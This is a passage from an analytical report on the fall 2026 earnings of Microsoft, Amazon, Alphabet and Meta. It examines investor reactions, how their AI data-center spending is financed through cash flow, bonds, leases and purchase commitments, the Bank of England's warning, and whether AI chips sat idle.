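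Hood gave two reasons for the beat. Microsoft's engineers had gotten more work out of its existing processors and storage, which freed capacity to sell to customers, and prices for using high-quality AI models were higher than the company had expected. The first reason matters because outside suppliers had delivered capacity late, so Microsoft had less new equipment than planned but still grew faster than it had forecast.

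Its older businesses did much worse. Revenue from Windows licenses and devices fell 22%, and revenue from Xbox content and services fell 2%. Growth in the number of business subscriptions to Microsoft 365, its office software, slowed from 7% to 5%. The value of new business contracts signed in the quarter fell 12%, although the year-earlier figure included an unusually large Azure deal.

Investors did not seem to mind. Microsoft's shares rose by nearly 6% at one point in the evening, though most reports put the gain at between 2% and 4%. The division that contains Windows, Xbox and advertising brings in only about 17% of Microsoft's revenue, so a decline there hurts Microsoft far less than a slowdown in search hurts Alphabet. Microsoft also forecast revenue of $96.0 billion to $97.1 billion for the next quarter, above expectations.

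On the call, Nadella argued that Microsoft's growth was healthier than that of some rivals because it came from many businesses. He said that selling a lot of capacity to about four customers could produce a few good quarters, but "that's not a business, as far as I'm concerned" (Millward (2026), in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*). The difference is one of degree, because Microsoft also has very large customers. Herrera reported that the AI developer Anthropic had committed to spend at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft's computing capacity by May 2033.

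### Amazon

On 29 October, Amazon reported strong cloud growth but weaker retail sales. Total sales rose 12% to $201.9 billion, slightly below expectations. Operating income rose from $17.4 billion to a record $28.1 billion. Bishop (2026) reported in *AWS growth hits 39%, its fastest in nearly five years* that earnings fell from $1.95 to $1.89 a share, missing analysts' estimates.

The fall in Amazon's earnings has little to do with how its business performed. It happened because the company had recorded a $9.5 billion pre-tax gain on its investment in Anthropic a year earlier, according to Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026). Analysts knew about that gain, so it doesn't explain why earnings fell short of their forecasts.

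AWS sales grew 39.3% to $46.0 billion, compared with 37% growth in the previous quarter. Growth sped up for the sixth quarter in a row. AWS brought in 23% of Amazon's sales and 63% of its operating income. Sales rose 6% in the North American retail segment and 5% in the international one. Sales at Amazon's online stores, which are part of both segments, grew only 2%, the slowest rate since early 2023, according to 鲍奕龙 in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

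Much of the retail slowdown came from the timing of Prime Day, Amazon's large annual sale. Amazon held it entirely in the third quarter in 2025, but moved it to the second quarter in most large countries in 2026. Amazon said that total sales growth would have been about four percentage points higher without the change. That is about $7 billion in sales, nearly all of which would have gone to the retail segments. Adding it back would raise their combined growth from 6% to about 11%.

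Amazon's forecast for October to December, which includes the holiday season, was also below expectations. Prime Day does not explain that shortfall, so the forecast is better evidence of weakness in retail than the third-quarter figures.

Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, spent much of the call arguing for more investment. He expects AWS to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028 and to exceed $1 trillion in yearly revenue within five to ten years. He argued that AI and ordinary cloud services increase demand for each other. Companies that move their data and software to AWS want to run AI models close to that data, and the AI programs then use more of Amazon's ordinary computing, storage and networking.

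AWS's sales are running at $184 billion a year. Growth of 40% a year would add about $74 billion in the first year and $103 billion in the second, bringing annual sales to about $361 billion. To reach $1 trillion in five years, AWS would have to keep growing at 40% a year. To reach it in ten, it would need only about 14% a year for the eight years after 2028. The ten-year timeline is much easier to believe, although it still assumes that the next two years go as Jassy expects.

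To meet Jassy's forecast, AWS would need to grow only slightly faster than it already does, and its contracts for future work have more than doubled in a year. But the same percentage growth requires far more new revenue each year as the business gets larger, and Amazon has to build the capacity first. Jassy also has an interest in a high forecast because he is asking investors to accept the spending. The shares fell about 7% that evening, so his forecast did not initially outweigh the bad news.

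### Did investors punish spending or weak results?

Journalists gave different reasons for the falls in Alphabet's and Amazon's shares. Miller (2026), in *Google parent Alphabet suffers nearly $500B Wall Street wipeout*, linked Alphabet's fall to fears about AI spending, and Herrera (2026), in *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit*, did the same for Amazon. Marketplace's *Here's why Alphabet stock plummeted today* (2026) cited disappointing ad sales and competition from chatbots. D'Innocenzio described Amazon's investors as both focused on its core operations and worried about the cash it was using.

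The companies whose shares fell should be those that spent more than investors expected if spending was the main cause, or those that missed their estimates if weak results were.

| Company | October change to 2026 spending forecast | Revenue against consensus | Cloud growth | Shares that evening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Lower end raised by $5 billion | Beat | No comparable business | Up more than 5%, later fell |
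| Alphabet | None | Missed | 103% | Down about 10% |
| Microsoft | Cut by $5 billion | Beat | 48% | Up about 2% to 4% |
| Amazon | None | Missed | 39% | Down about 7% |

The evening share moves match the revenue column exactly but fit the spending column poorly. Shares in the only company that raised its spending forecast rose at first, while the two companies whose shares fell had left their forecasts unchanged. Alphabet is the clearest example. Wheatley reported that its capital spending for the quarter was $51.4 billion, below the $55.1 billion analysts had expected, but its shares still had their worst day ever.

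Cloud growth does not explain why investors treated the companies differently either. Alphabet's cloud business grew more than twice as fast as Microsoft's, and Google Cloud added about $16 billion in revenue in a year, more than AWS or Azure.

Four companies are a very small sample, and evening prices are unreliable because few shares trade after the market closes. Meta's later fall also counts against a simple explanation based on results. The term "weak core business" is flexible too, since Windows was Microsoft's core business for decades, and people would have called its 22% fall a weak core if Microsoft's shares had dropped. The explanation works better if "core" means the business investors expect to produce most of the future profit, which is search for Alphabet and Azure for Microsoft.

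The July 2026 results seem at first to support the spending explanation. Microsoft's shares rose 15.5% on 30 July, their best day in nearly 18 years. Choe (2026), in *Microsoft’s best day in markets since 2008*, wrote that investors may have cared as much about Microsoft not announcing a big increase in spending as about its profit beating expectations. Meta's shares fell 8% the same day after the company raised the lower end of its spending forecast.

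But Meta had also missed profit estimates in July. In October it raised the lower end of its spending forecast again, this time while beating revenue estimates, and the shares initially rose. Microsoft's October report also weakens the spending explanation. The company went further than in July and cut its spending forecast because of late deliveries, while Azure's growth sped up again. If investors mainly wanted restraint, the shares should have risen sharply again, but the evening gain was a fraction of July's. More likely, the July jump had already raised expectations for Azure.

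Chip companies' share prices on 30 July also suggest that investors were not celebrating lower spending. Micron, which makes memory chips, rose 18.4%, and the chip designer AMD rose 13%. Both companies depend on the hyperscalers' spending, so investors who welcomed a cut would have had little reason to buy them. This is only modest evidence, because chip shares were recovering from earlier losses that week.

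Spending still matters because it affects how strongly investors react to a disappointment. Advertising profits help pay for Alphabet's data centers, so when search growth slows, investors have to ask whether the company can keep building at the same rate without more borrowing. If Alphabet were spending half as much, that question would hardly arise, and the same 12% growth would probably have worried investors less.

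AI spending also seems to have affected Alphabet's profits more directly. Operating income was $2.6 billion below analysts' expectations, and the shortfall in search revenue would explain only about $1.7 billion of that even if all of it would have been profit. Costs were therefore probably higher than analysts expected. Thomas Monteiro, an analyst at Investing.com, told Wheatley that AI spending had until then hurt only Alphabet's cash flow, but "this quarter it started showing up in profits too". He expects the pressure on profits to grow as Alphabet records more depreciation on its purchases.

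## Where did the money come from?

Most of the money came from the companies' own businesses. Over the twelve months to September 2026, the four hyperscalers' combined operating cash flow covered their cash capital spending with about $62 billion left over, down from $209 billion a year earlier. From July to September, Microsoft was the only one of the five companies that took in more cash than it spent. The other four had to draw on savings or raise money through bonds, new shares, leases, and projects that outside investors mostly own.

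### How fast the surplus shrank

Alphabet generated $42.3 billion in operating cash flow in the quarter and had $51.4 billion in capital spending, which left its free cash flow at minus $9.1 billion. It still reported a profit of $26.2 billion because most of the depreciation on that spending will be recorded in later periods.

Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, blamed capital spending but also named inventory for sales of complete TPU systems and a European Commission fine over Google's Android software. Alphabet's inventory absorbed $3.2 billion of cash in the quarter and, according to Rijo, the fine cost $5.2 billion. Without those two uses of cash, free cash flow would have been about minus $0.6 billion.

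Only the fine is clearly a one-off. Inventory turns back into cash when Alphabet sells the systems, but the company will have to keep buying more while that business grows. Its inventory has risen from $2.4 billion to $13.3 billion since the end of 2025. Adding back the fine alone gives free cash flow of minus $3.9 billion.

Alphabet's free cash flow was negative for the second quarter in a row, and the next quarter could easily be worse. The company's forecast implies capital spending of $63 billion to $73 billion from October to December. If operating cash flow stays at $42.3 billion, free cash flow would be between about minus $21 billion and minus $31 billion.

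Amazon publishes its free cash flow for twelve months at a time. The latest figure was minus $42.4 billion, compared with plus $14.8 billion a year earlier. The Associated Press' *Why Wall Street tumbled to its worst day since June* (2026) reported that Amazon "spent $94.8 billion on property and equipment", but that number is the increase in spending over the previous year. The amounts in Newsroom America's summary of the results confirm this:

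| Twelve months to September | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | $130.7 billion | $168.3 billion | +$37.6 billion |
| Net purchases of property and equipment | $115.9 billion | $210.7 billion | +$94.8 billion |
| Free cash flow | $14.8 billion | −$42.4 billion | −$57.2 billion |

Amazon therefore spent more than twice as much as the news report suggested. Its operating cash flow grew 29%, which is fast for such a large company, but its purchases grew 82%.

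Meta's free cash flow was also negative in the quarter, and Quiroz-Gutierrez reported the same for SpaceX. Microsoft has the most room to spend, having generated almost $183 billion of operating cash flow in its last fiscal year, which ended in June.

Fitzgerald added up the four hyperscalers' free cash flow over twelve months. In the table below, the amounts for Microsoft and Meta are his totals minus the other two companies' free cash flow.

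| Free cash flow, twelve months to September | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $14.8 billion | −$42.4 billion |
| Alphabet | about $73 billion | $19.7 billion |
| Microsoft and Meta together | about $121 billion | about $85 billion |
| Total | $209.1 billion | $62.4 billion |

The total is approximate because the companies define free cash flow differently. It also makes the group's finances look stronger than they are, because Microsoft's spare cash does not pay for Amazon's data centers.

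Most of the decline is very recent. The four companies' free cash flow for the twelve months to the end of June was still $150.6 billion. The total to the end of September includes the third quarter of 2026 instead of the third quarter of 2025, so free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026 must have been about $88 billion lower than a year earlier. Alphabet accounts for $33.5 billion of the difference.

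### Bonds

A bond is a loan that a company divides into pieces and sells to investors. The company pays interest each year and returns the full amount on a fixed date. Companies often call their bonds notes.

Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of notes from July to September. Its debt had grown from $16 billion to $100 billion by July, according to *Alphabet borrows $100bn to pay for AI investments* (Saran, 2026). If it repaid none of that debt during the quarter, it owed about $129 billion at the end of September.

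Including $12.4 billion from selling stock, Alphabet raised $41.1 billion, $32 billion more than its cash shortfall for the quarter. That surplus would just cover the worst case for the fourth quarter calculated above. The company also kept cash for data centers by buying back no shares, although it had bought some a year earlier.

The Bank of England expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the amount in 2025. That is about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). It also equals more than a third of the $828 billion that the five companies may spend this year, though the comparison is loose because the Bank's list of hyperscalers probably includes Oracle.

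Borrowing suits these companies because lenders trust them and it doesn't dilute existing shareholders. One drawback is that servers wear out quickly. A company that uses ten-year notes to buy servers that last six years will still owe the full amount for four years after replacing them.

### New shares

A company that sells new shares never has to repay the money, but its existing shareholders then own a smaller part of the business. Alphabet's $12.4 billion of stock sales equaled only about 0.3% of its market value, so its existing shareholders' stake shrank only slightly. After its share price fell 12.6% on 29 October, Alphabet would have to sell about 14% more shares to raise the same amount.

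Issuing new shares can also weaken Mark Zuckerberg's control of Meta, because new shares usually carry votes. Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, has 60.6% of the votes. In October, Meta announced plans for a class of shares with no votes. According to *Meta’s new class of nonvoting stock lets Zuckerberg fund AI* (Hoffman, 2026), Meta could use these shares to buy other companies, recruit AI researchers or raise cash without weakening his control.

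Suppose there are 100 votes and Zuckerberg has 60.6 of them. If Meta sold ordinary shares carrying another 21.2 votes, his share would fall to half. If it sold non-voting shares instead, he would keep 60.6% of the votes however many it sold.

Rijo (2026), in *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions*, concluded that Meta might have to start raising money as early as the fall of 2026. But Meta could have raised about $700 billion by selling ordinary shares without Zuckerberg losing his voting majority, according to a filing cited by Gerut (2026), in *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California*. That would pay for about five years of capital spending at the 2026 rate.

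The need for AI money is therefore a weak explanation for the timing. Another reason, according to Gerut, is that the new shares could help Zuckerberg pay a possible California wealth tax, because he could sell them without giving up votes. Some shareholders have sued to block the plan, accusing him of being "fixated with his control" (Dina, 2026, *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan*). The plan could still matter for AI later, since the $700 billion would shrink if Meta's share price fell.

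### Leases and part-owned data centers

A company can also rent a data center from a landlord who raises the money to build it. The company then pays over the life of the lease. Signing a lease usually adds nothing to the company's reported debt or capital spending until the lease begins.

*Purchase Commitments, Explained* (Sean, 2026), which compares the companies' quarterly filings, reports that Meta has signed leases worth $355.7 billion that have not yet begun. That is more than Amazon's $164.9 billion and Alphabet's $130.5 billion combined. Meta's leases start as late as 2036 and run for up to 30 years. Alphabet's, which are mostly for data centers and energy, start between 2026 and 2031 and run for one to 26 years.

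On its October call, Alphabet gave a larger figure, $152 billion, but this covered "pre-commencement leases and other obligations". The leases account for $130.5 billion, so the other obligations must come to about $21.5 billion.

Meta leases and partly owns its projects in Louisiana and Texas. It owns 20% of each, so outside investors have to provide about $33 billion of the $41 billion cost. Meta's rent will then provide their return.

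The arrangement spares Meta a large payment now, but it is probably more expensive than borrowing. If Meta borrowed the $33 billion at 5%, it would pay $1.65 billion in interest a year. Investors in a single project usually want a higher return than 5%. If they wanted 7%, the rent would have to include $2.3 billion a year for their return, before they recovered any of their investment. These rates are illustrative, as Meta's actual rent depends on the contracts.

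The lease determines how much risk Meta avoids in return for the extra cost. If Meta can leave after a few years, the investors bear much of the risk that nobody will want the data center. Meta bears most of that risk if it has to stay for decades or has promised to compensate the investors for a fall in the building's value. Its 20% stake is therefore a poor guide to how much it could lose.

Alphabet takes on a similar risk through guarantees. It has promised up to $98.5 billion to support other companies' data centers and power equipment, according to Rijo's account of its quarterly filing. For example, a small developer might want to build a data center for an AI startup, but banks may refuse to lend because the startup could fail. If Alphabet promises to cover the rent in that case, the developer can borrow, and Alphabet pays only if the startup can't.

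Alphabet will probably never have to pay most of that $98.5 billion. But tenants are most likely to fail when demand for AI computing is weak, which is also when Alphabet's own data centers would earn less. In some of these arrangements, suppliers also fund their own customers, which makes it harder to tell how much of the demand is independent.

### Purchase commitments

A purchase commitment is a binding promise to buy something later. It does not count as debt, because the supplier has not yet delivered anything. If a chip maker fails to deliver, the buyer generally owes nothing.

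Alphabet had $924.4 billion of purchase commitments at the end of September. Three months earlier, it had reported $811 billion of purchase commitments and other contractual obligations (Chang, 2026, *Alphabet's purchase commitments surge past US$800 billion amid AI infrastructure expansion*). If the two figures cover the same things, the total grew by 14% in one quarter.

About $802 billion of the $924 billion comes from contracts with more than a year left. These include agreements that reserve factory capacity for Alphabet's equipment until 2032, with most of the payments due by the end of 2031. Energy contracts run for three to 26 years, and the latest ends in 2054. The remaining $122 billion is mainly ordinary purchase orders.

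Alphabet has to pay $213.4 billion of the total within twelve months, which is more than its operating cash flow of about $180 billion over the past twelve months. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because some of the commitments are for running costs, which are already deducted from operating cash flow, and others are for inventory that Alphabet will sell. But it still shows that the company is relying on rapid growth, outside money or both.

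Alphabet can't easily get out of its energy contracts, which generally require it to pay for a minimum amount of power even if it uses none, and to pay substantial fees for ending a contract early. The supply agreements are probably more flexible than the headline figure implies, because Alphabet counts the maximum where the price or quantity can vary and may end up paying less. The ordinary purchase orders are likely the easiest to change, since Amazon describes its own as generally cancellable.

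Amazon and Meta count their commitments more narrowly, so the companies' totals are not comparable:

| At the end of September 2026 | Purchase commitments | How the company counts them |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $924.4 billion | Includes ordinary orders; uses the maximum where terms vary |
| Meta | $454.5 billion | Only contracts it cannot cancel; uses the minimum where terms vary |
| Amazon | $254.4 billion | Leaves out most cancellable orders; uses the minimum where terms vary |
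| Microsoft | No total published | |

Amazon's total consists of $159.6 billion for property and equipment and $94.8 billion for energy, digital content and software. The yearly increase in Amazon's equipment purchases is also $94.8 billion, but this is a coincidence.

The payment dates give a better idea of how quickly each company could cut back. Meta has to pay $45.9 billion of its commitments from October to December 2026, and its forecast for capital spending in those months is $49 billion to $59 billion. Some of the commitments are for renting computing capacity, which may not count as capital spending, but Meta still has little room to cut before the end of the year. It has to pay another $121.4 billion in 2027.

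Amazon has more freedom to cut its spending. It expects to spend well over $220 billion in 2027, but its binding contracts for property and equipment so far cover $63.9 billion of that, or less than 30%. Canceling the rest could still be costly, because an unfinished data center earns nothing.

### What higher interest rates add

The companies are borrowing at a time of high interest rates. The yield on ten-year US government bonds, which strongly influences what companies pay, was 4.93% on 30 October and had been above 5.30% earlier in the month. An increase of about 0.37 percentage points would add roughly $106 million a year to the interest on $28.7 billion of notes. That is a small amount for Alphabet, which earned $40.6 billion of operating income in one quarter.

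If interest rates rose by one percentage point, hyperscalers would pay about $3 billion more a year in interest on the $305 billion of bonds that the Bank of England expects them to issue in 2026. Companies this large could manage that. If their existing bonds have fixed rates, higher rates would affect only new borrowing, but the companies plan to borrow a lot more.

Interest matters more for buildings than for chips. Suppose a company borrows $10 billion for servers that last six years, and another $10 billion for a building that lasts 25. The table shows the cost of each in the first year, when the company still owes the full amount.

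| First-year cost | Servers | Building |
|---|---|---|
| Depreciation | $1.67 billion | $0.40 billion |
| Interest at 5% | $0.50 billion | $0.50 billion |
| Total at 5% | $2.17 billion | $0.90 billion |
| Total at 6% | $2.27 billion | $1.00 billion |
| Increase | 5% | 11% |

The extra point of interest costs $100 million a year in both cases, but it is a much larger share of the building's cost. With Alphabet's mix of about 65% servers and networking equipment and 35% data centers, the total would rise about 6%. Higher rates alone are therefore unlikely to stop a hyperscaler from building. They are a bigger problem for companies that mainly own buildings and for smaller AI companies that already pay more to borrow.

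### The Bank of England's warning

On 26 November, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warned that AI financing was becoming "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank was mainly concerned that these arrangements tie more lenders, investors and companies together, so trouble at one is more likely to spread to others. It also thought AI investment might be pushing up interest rates around the world, which would make borrowing more expensive for governments and households.

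The Bank of England estimated that hyperscalers' debts and other commitments had passed $4 trillion. This is not a forecast of losses. The estimate adds leases, purchase commitments and guarantees to existing debt (EconoTimes, *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure*, 2026), and covers Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX (Faisal, *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*, 2026).

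The purchase commitments and future leases of Alphabet, Meta and Amazon come to about $2.3 trillion, though the companies count them differently. If the Bank used similar figures, more than half of its total is promises to pay for things the companies have not yet received. Those promises could still cause trouble, because a company that has to keep buying equipment after demand falls may need to borrow when lenders are least willing to lend.

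The Bank also found that the recent swings in AI shares had caused little trouble in other markets and that the British financial system had been resilient. But it expected the need for financing to grow in 2027.

Even JPMorgan's optimistic forecast has hyperscalers spending about $200 billion more than their operating cash flow in 2027, although the usual reply is that these companies are extremely profitable and have little debt for their size. In June, the bank described AI spending as increasingly profitable "for now". It expected hyperscalers' operating cash flow to exceed $900 billion by 2027, according to Estrada (2026), in *AI spending boom accelerates as Big Tech pours trillions into infrastructure*, and expected them to spend more than $1.1 trillion that year.

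JPMorgan expects AI-related debt to reach $4.1 trillion and AI capital spending worldwide to total $5.5 trillion through 2030. If the two forecasts cover the same projects, debt would pay for about three quarters of the spending. In its *Financial Stability Report* (2025), the Bank of England expected outside money of all kinds to pay for only about half of AI infrastructure over five years.

How indebted Alphabet looks depends heavily on what counts as debt. The table compares its obligations, excluding leases that have already begun, with its operating cash flow of about $180 billion over the past twelve months.

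| What is included | Amount | Years of operating cash flow |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowing | about $129 billion | 0.7 |
| Borrowing, future leases and guarantees | about $358 billion | 2.0 |
| All of these and purchase commitments | about $1.28 trillion | 7.1 |

The reply is right on the first measure, since Alphabet could repay everything it has borrowed with less than nine months of operating cash flow if it stopped building. The last measure exaggerates the danger, because Alphabet would receive equipment and electricity for most of the money and some contracts are counted at their maximum. The middle measure is probably the fairest for judging how much Alphabet might owe if AI demand disappointed, though it too assumes that Alphabet would have to pay on every guarantee.

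Alphabet is also one of the strongest borrowers in the industry. The Bank reported that investors were demanding higher interest from AI companies with lower credit ratings than from safer borrowers. The lower-rated companies have much smaller profits to fall back on, so the hyperscalers' low debt only partly addresses the Bank's warning.

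## Were AI chips sitting idle?

Some chips were probably idle, because data centers often open late, but the evidence from 2026 points to a shortage of working capacity rather than a surplus of chips. The best-known evidence for idle chips, Satya Nadella's remark about chips "sitting in inventory", was a year old when the October reports came out, and it described a shortage of places to install chips, not of customers.

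### The "sitting in inventory" remark

Nadella made the remark on the BG2 podcast around 1 November 2025, in a joint interview with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. The host, Brad Gerstner, asked whether they agreed with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that there was no chance of a glut of computing power in the next two to three years. Nadella replied that his biggest issue was power, not a glut. According to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft CEO says the company doesn't have enough electricity*, he said a company that cannot build fast enough near a power supply may have "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in". He said this was his problem "today", because he lacked "warm shells", meaning finished buildings with power and cooling.

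Nadella therefore confirmed that Microsoft had chips it could not use, but he didn't say how many or how long they had been unused. Some later accounts added an amount. Introl's *Hyperscaler CapEx Hits $690B in 2026*, a blog post from a data center contractor, describes "billions of dollars" of processors that "collect dust in Microsoft warehouses". It also quotes Amy Hood saying that Microsoft had been short of capacity for many quarters.

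Microsoft had warned of that shortage in the same week as the podcast. Foley (2025) reported in *Microsoft Q1 FY’26 earnings* that the company's executives expected cloud capacity to stay short until at least June 2026.

Millward's and Herrera's accounts of the October 2026 call contain no similar remark, and neither does AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*, a detailed summary of the call. Microsoft had said in July that it cut the time between a new GPU's arrival and its first use by nearly 50% over the previous fiscal year. AlphaSense reports a further cut of about 20% in the latest quarter for the GB300, a recent Nvidia chip.

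Those times should have been getting longer if chips were piling up. But the figures cover only Microsoft's largest regions, and percentages alone do not show whether a typical chip waits days or months.

### What Microsoft was short of in 2026

In October 2026, Microsoft's problem was that outside capacity was late, which had reduced its capital spending and its forecast for the year. Unused chips would not have had that effect, because capital spending includes chips sitting in a warehouse but not capacity that has yet to arrive.

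Creative Strategies' *The Hyperscaler Capacity Partner Hierarchy* explains that some outside suppliers rent hyperscalers only a site and a building, where the hyperscaler installs its own servers, while others also buy and run the servers. AlphaSense describes Microsoft's late contracts as "GPU-as-a-service", which suggests the second arrangement. If so, any chips waiting at those sites would probably belong to the supplier.

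Many of these suppliers are "neoclouds", young companies that specialize in renting out AI chips. Business Insider used satellite images to trace Microsoft's missing capacity to construction delays at its neocloud partners, according to ServerNews' *У неооблачных партнёров Microsoft возникли задержки со строительством ИИ ЦОД* (2026). One partner, IREN, may need weeks or months longer to finish a data center in Texas. Microsoft was also reviewing projects tied to IREN and two other neoclouds, Nebius and Nscale, and dropping some it considered risky, according to EconoTimes' *IREN and Microsoft Revise Texas Data Center Schedule; Delays Possible* (2026).

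Nscale had planned to install about 104,000 GB300 chips at another Texas site and to start supplying Microsoft from the third quarter of 2026, according to Measured AI's *Neoclouds*. Microsoft reported late deliveries in that quarter, although this site may not have been among the causes. In mid-October, *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk* (Wheatley, 2026) reported that Microsoft had canceled a British data center project with Nscale. The most likely explanation for canceling capacity during a shortage is that Microsoft doubted Nscale could deliver, but it may also have found enough capacity elsewhere.

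Microsoft was also rationing the chips it had. In July, its executives told Business Insider that the company's own AI products came first and Azure customers got what was left, according to The Next Web's *Nadella won't call it a bubble*. Hood had described the same order in January: the Copilot assistants for office work and programming, then research and development, then Azure. She said Azure would have grown more than 40%, instead of 39%, if it had received those chips.

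This rationing makes it hard for outsiders to judge how fully Microsoft's chips are used. A chip that runs Copilot all day may be fully used but adds nothing to Azure's revenue, so comparing Microsoft's chip purchases with Azure's sales will make its chips look less used than they are.

The Next Web reported that Amazon had supplied capacity after a series of outages at GitHub, Microsoft's service for programmers, and that Microsoft was considering renting more from Amazon and Google. This is better evidence of a shortage than Microsoft executives' statements, because a company with plenty of usable chips would have little reason to rent from competitors.

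Microsoft appears to have caused part of Nadella's shortage of warm shells itself. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks data centers with satellite images, found that Microsoft had frozen several of its building projects, which reduced its capacity for 2025 and 2026. SemiAnalysis believed these sites already had energy and all the necessary approvals.

### From chip order to revenue

An AI chip earns money only after a series of steps, most of which have nothing to do with chips:

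1. The manufacturer delivers the chips, usually already built into servers.
2. A builder finishes the data center.
3. The utility connects the site to the grid, which can require new power lines and transformers. Some sites generate their own electricity instead.
4. Contractors install and test the cooling system.
5. Technicians install the servers, connect them to each other and test them.
6. A customer, or the company itself, starts running work on them.

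Much of this can happen at the same time, but the chips can't run until the last step is finished. Servers take less time to obtain than buildings, so a careful company orders them later. Suppose it orders servers to arrive in July, when the building should be ready, but the grid connection slips to December. The servers then sit idle for five months, even if customers have already signed contracts for all of them.

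The reported delays are mostly in construction and power. Delfineo (2026), an April business briefing, named electricians, transformers and grid capacity as the main limits, rather than GPUs or money. Builders were paying up to 30% more for labor at remote sites. Construction was under way on one building at a planned 1.2-gigawatt campus for OpenAI in Milam County, Texas.

Estimates of how common the delays are vary a lot. SynMax, a firm that analyzes satellite images, estimated that 40% of AI data center construction sites may be more than three months late, according to a summary by AllMind. The slow sites included projects involving Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, but the companies denied being late.

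SemiAnalysis disputes another common claim, that half of the American data centers planned for 2026 face cancellation or delay. It says the underlying data probably covers mainly large, publicly announced projects, many from inexperienced developers. By its count, the top two hyperscalers alone had more than 5 gigawatts under construction on their own sites. The objection seems sound and fits Microsoft's trouble with neoclouds. SynMax's 40% figure is more useful, but it is an estimate of late construction and does not measure how many chips were waiting.

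A late data center usually delays revenue rather than eliminating it. In late 2025, CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds, cut its revenue forecast for the year because an outside developer was late finishing a data center. Bisnow reported that the customer agreed to change the contract and that CoreWeave expected the revenue in early 2026. A smaller company with large debts might not survive such a delay, and not every customer would agree to wait.

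### Waiting, underused or unwanted?

People use "idle chips" for three different problems, which look different in a company's accounts:

| Problem | What the accounts would show | Evidence in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips are waiting for power or a building | High capital spending, little depreciation so far, and a growing total of assets not yet in use | Good evidence of late sites, but no reliable count of chips |
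| Chips are installed but little used | Depreciation growing faster than revenue, and falling profit margins | Little sign of it at Microsoft |
| Nobody wants the chips | Falling prices, a shrinking backlog and write-downs (charges for assets that have lost their value) | Very little |

Some critics doubt that all the chips are running. Zitron (2026) raised the question in September in *Where're All The AI Chips?* The question is reasonable because hyperscalers do not usually publish how many chips they have in storage or how heavily they use the installed ones.

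By a rough estimate, the capacity Microsoft added from April to June 2026 could have held most or all of the hardware it bought in those months. It spent about $27 billion on short-lived assets, mainly processors, and added about a gigawatt of capacity. Nscale's Texas plan put 104,000 chips on 234 megawatts, or about 444,000 chips per gigawatt. If each chip costs $50,000 to $60,000 with its share of the server and networking equipment, a gigawatt holds $22 billion to $27 billion of hardware.

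This is weak evidence because the prices are assumed and some of the new capacity may have come with a supplier's chips already installed. The next quarter looks less reassuring, because Microsoft's spending on short-lived assets rose to about $34 billion while the number of data centers it added fell from 31 to 24. Higher memory prices explain some of the increase, and data centers vary in size, but a growing stock of idle chips would produce the same pattern.

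Microsoft's profit margins are better evidence that its installed chips were in use. AlphaSense reports that margins on individual Azure products improved. If many installed chips had been mostly idle, margins should have fallen, because chips depreciate whether or not anyone uses them. In July, Microsoft also said that extra capacity from efficiency gains and earlier deliveries was "quickly monetized".

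A chip can be busy without doing much useful work, for instance because it spends much of its time waiting for data. Microsoft said infrastructure improvements had increased the amount of Copilot work its systems could handle by more than 50% in one quarter. A gain that large suggests its chips had been doing much less than they could. Better engineering can fix this kind of underuse, which does not mean there were too few customers.

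There is even less evidence that nobody wanted the chips. Based on figures from Wheatley (2026), in *Microsoft's stock rises on solid earnings and revenue beat*, Azure's revenue was about $850 million above analysts' forecast despite the late capacity. Prices for AI models were also higher than Microsoft had expected, and growth sped up at Google Cloud and AWS. If the three companies had large amounts of unwanted capacity, they would more likely have been cutting prices to attract customers.

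The backlog is less reassuring about future demand. Microsoft's was $677 billion in October, almost unchanged from $678 billion in July. The July figure was up 84% from a year earlier, but only 25% excluding OpenAI. If OpenAI could not pay for the capacity it has ordered, chips that were scarce in 2026 could become surplus quite quickly. The October results show no sign that this had happened.

### What a six-month wait costs

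Under American accounting rules, a company starts depreciating servers only when they are installed and ready for use.

Suppose also that the servers earn $3 billion a year after electricity and other running costs when fully used, and $600 million when mostly idle. The table compares the first six months.

| First six months | Fully used | Waiting in a warehouse | Installed but mostly idle |
|---|---|---|---|
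| Cash paid for servers | $10 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Income after running costs | $1.50 billion | $0 | $0.30 billion |
| Depreciation | $0.83 billion | $0 | $0.83 billion |
| Operating profit | $0.67 billion | $0 | −$0.53 billion |

Servers waiting to be installed earn the least but do not produce a loss, so they are easy to miss in a company's reported profit.

The wait still costs money. If the company's lenders and shareholders expect a return of 8% a year, tying up $10 billion for six months costs $400 million. The servers also lose value as newer chips come out. If that loss is 20% a year, it comes to about $1 billion during the wait. The total is $1.4 billion, or 14% of the purchase price.

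The $1.5 billion of missing income is largely the same loss measured differently, so adding the two would count most of the loss twice. The company can still earn money from the servers later, but at lower prices.

The result depends mostly on how fast the servers lose value, which is part of the dispute over how long AI chips last. If they lose 40% of their value a year, the six-month wait would cost $2.4 billion.

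Some of the cost may appear later as higher depreciation. If the company still retires the servers on the date it originally planned, it would have to spread the $10 billion over only five and a half years, and the yearly charge would be $1.82 billion instead of $1.67 billion.

These costs explain why Microsoft works to shorten installation times. If leaving equipment idle for six months costs 14% of its price, getting $34 billion of equipment running one week sooner would save about $180 million.

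## Was the spending earning a return?

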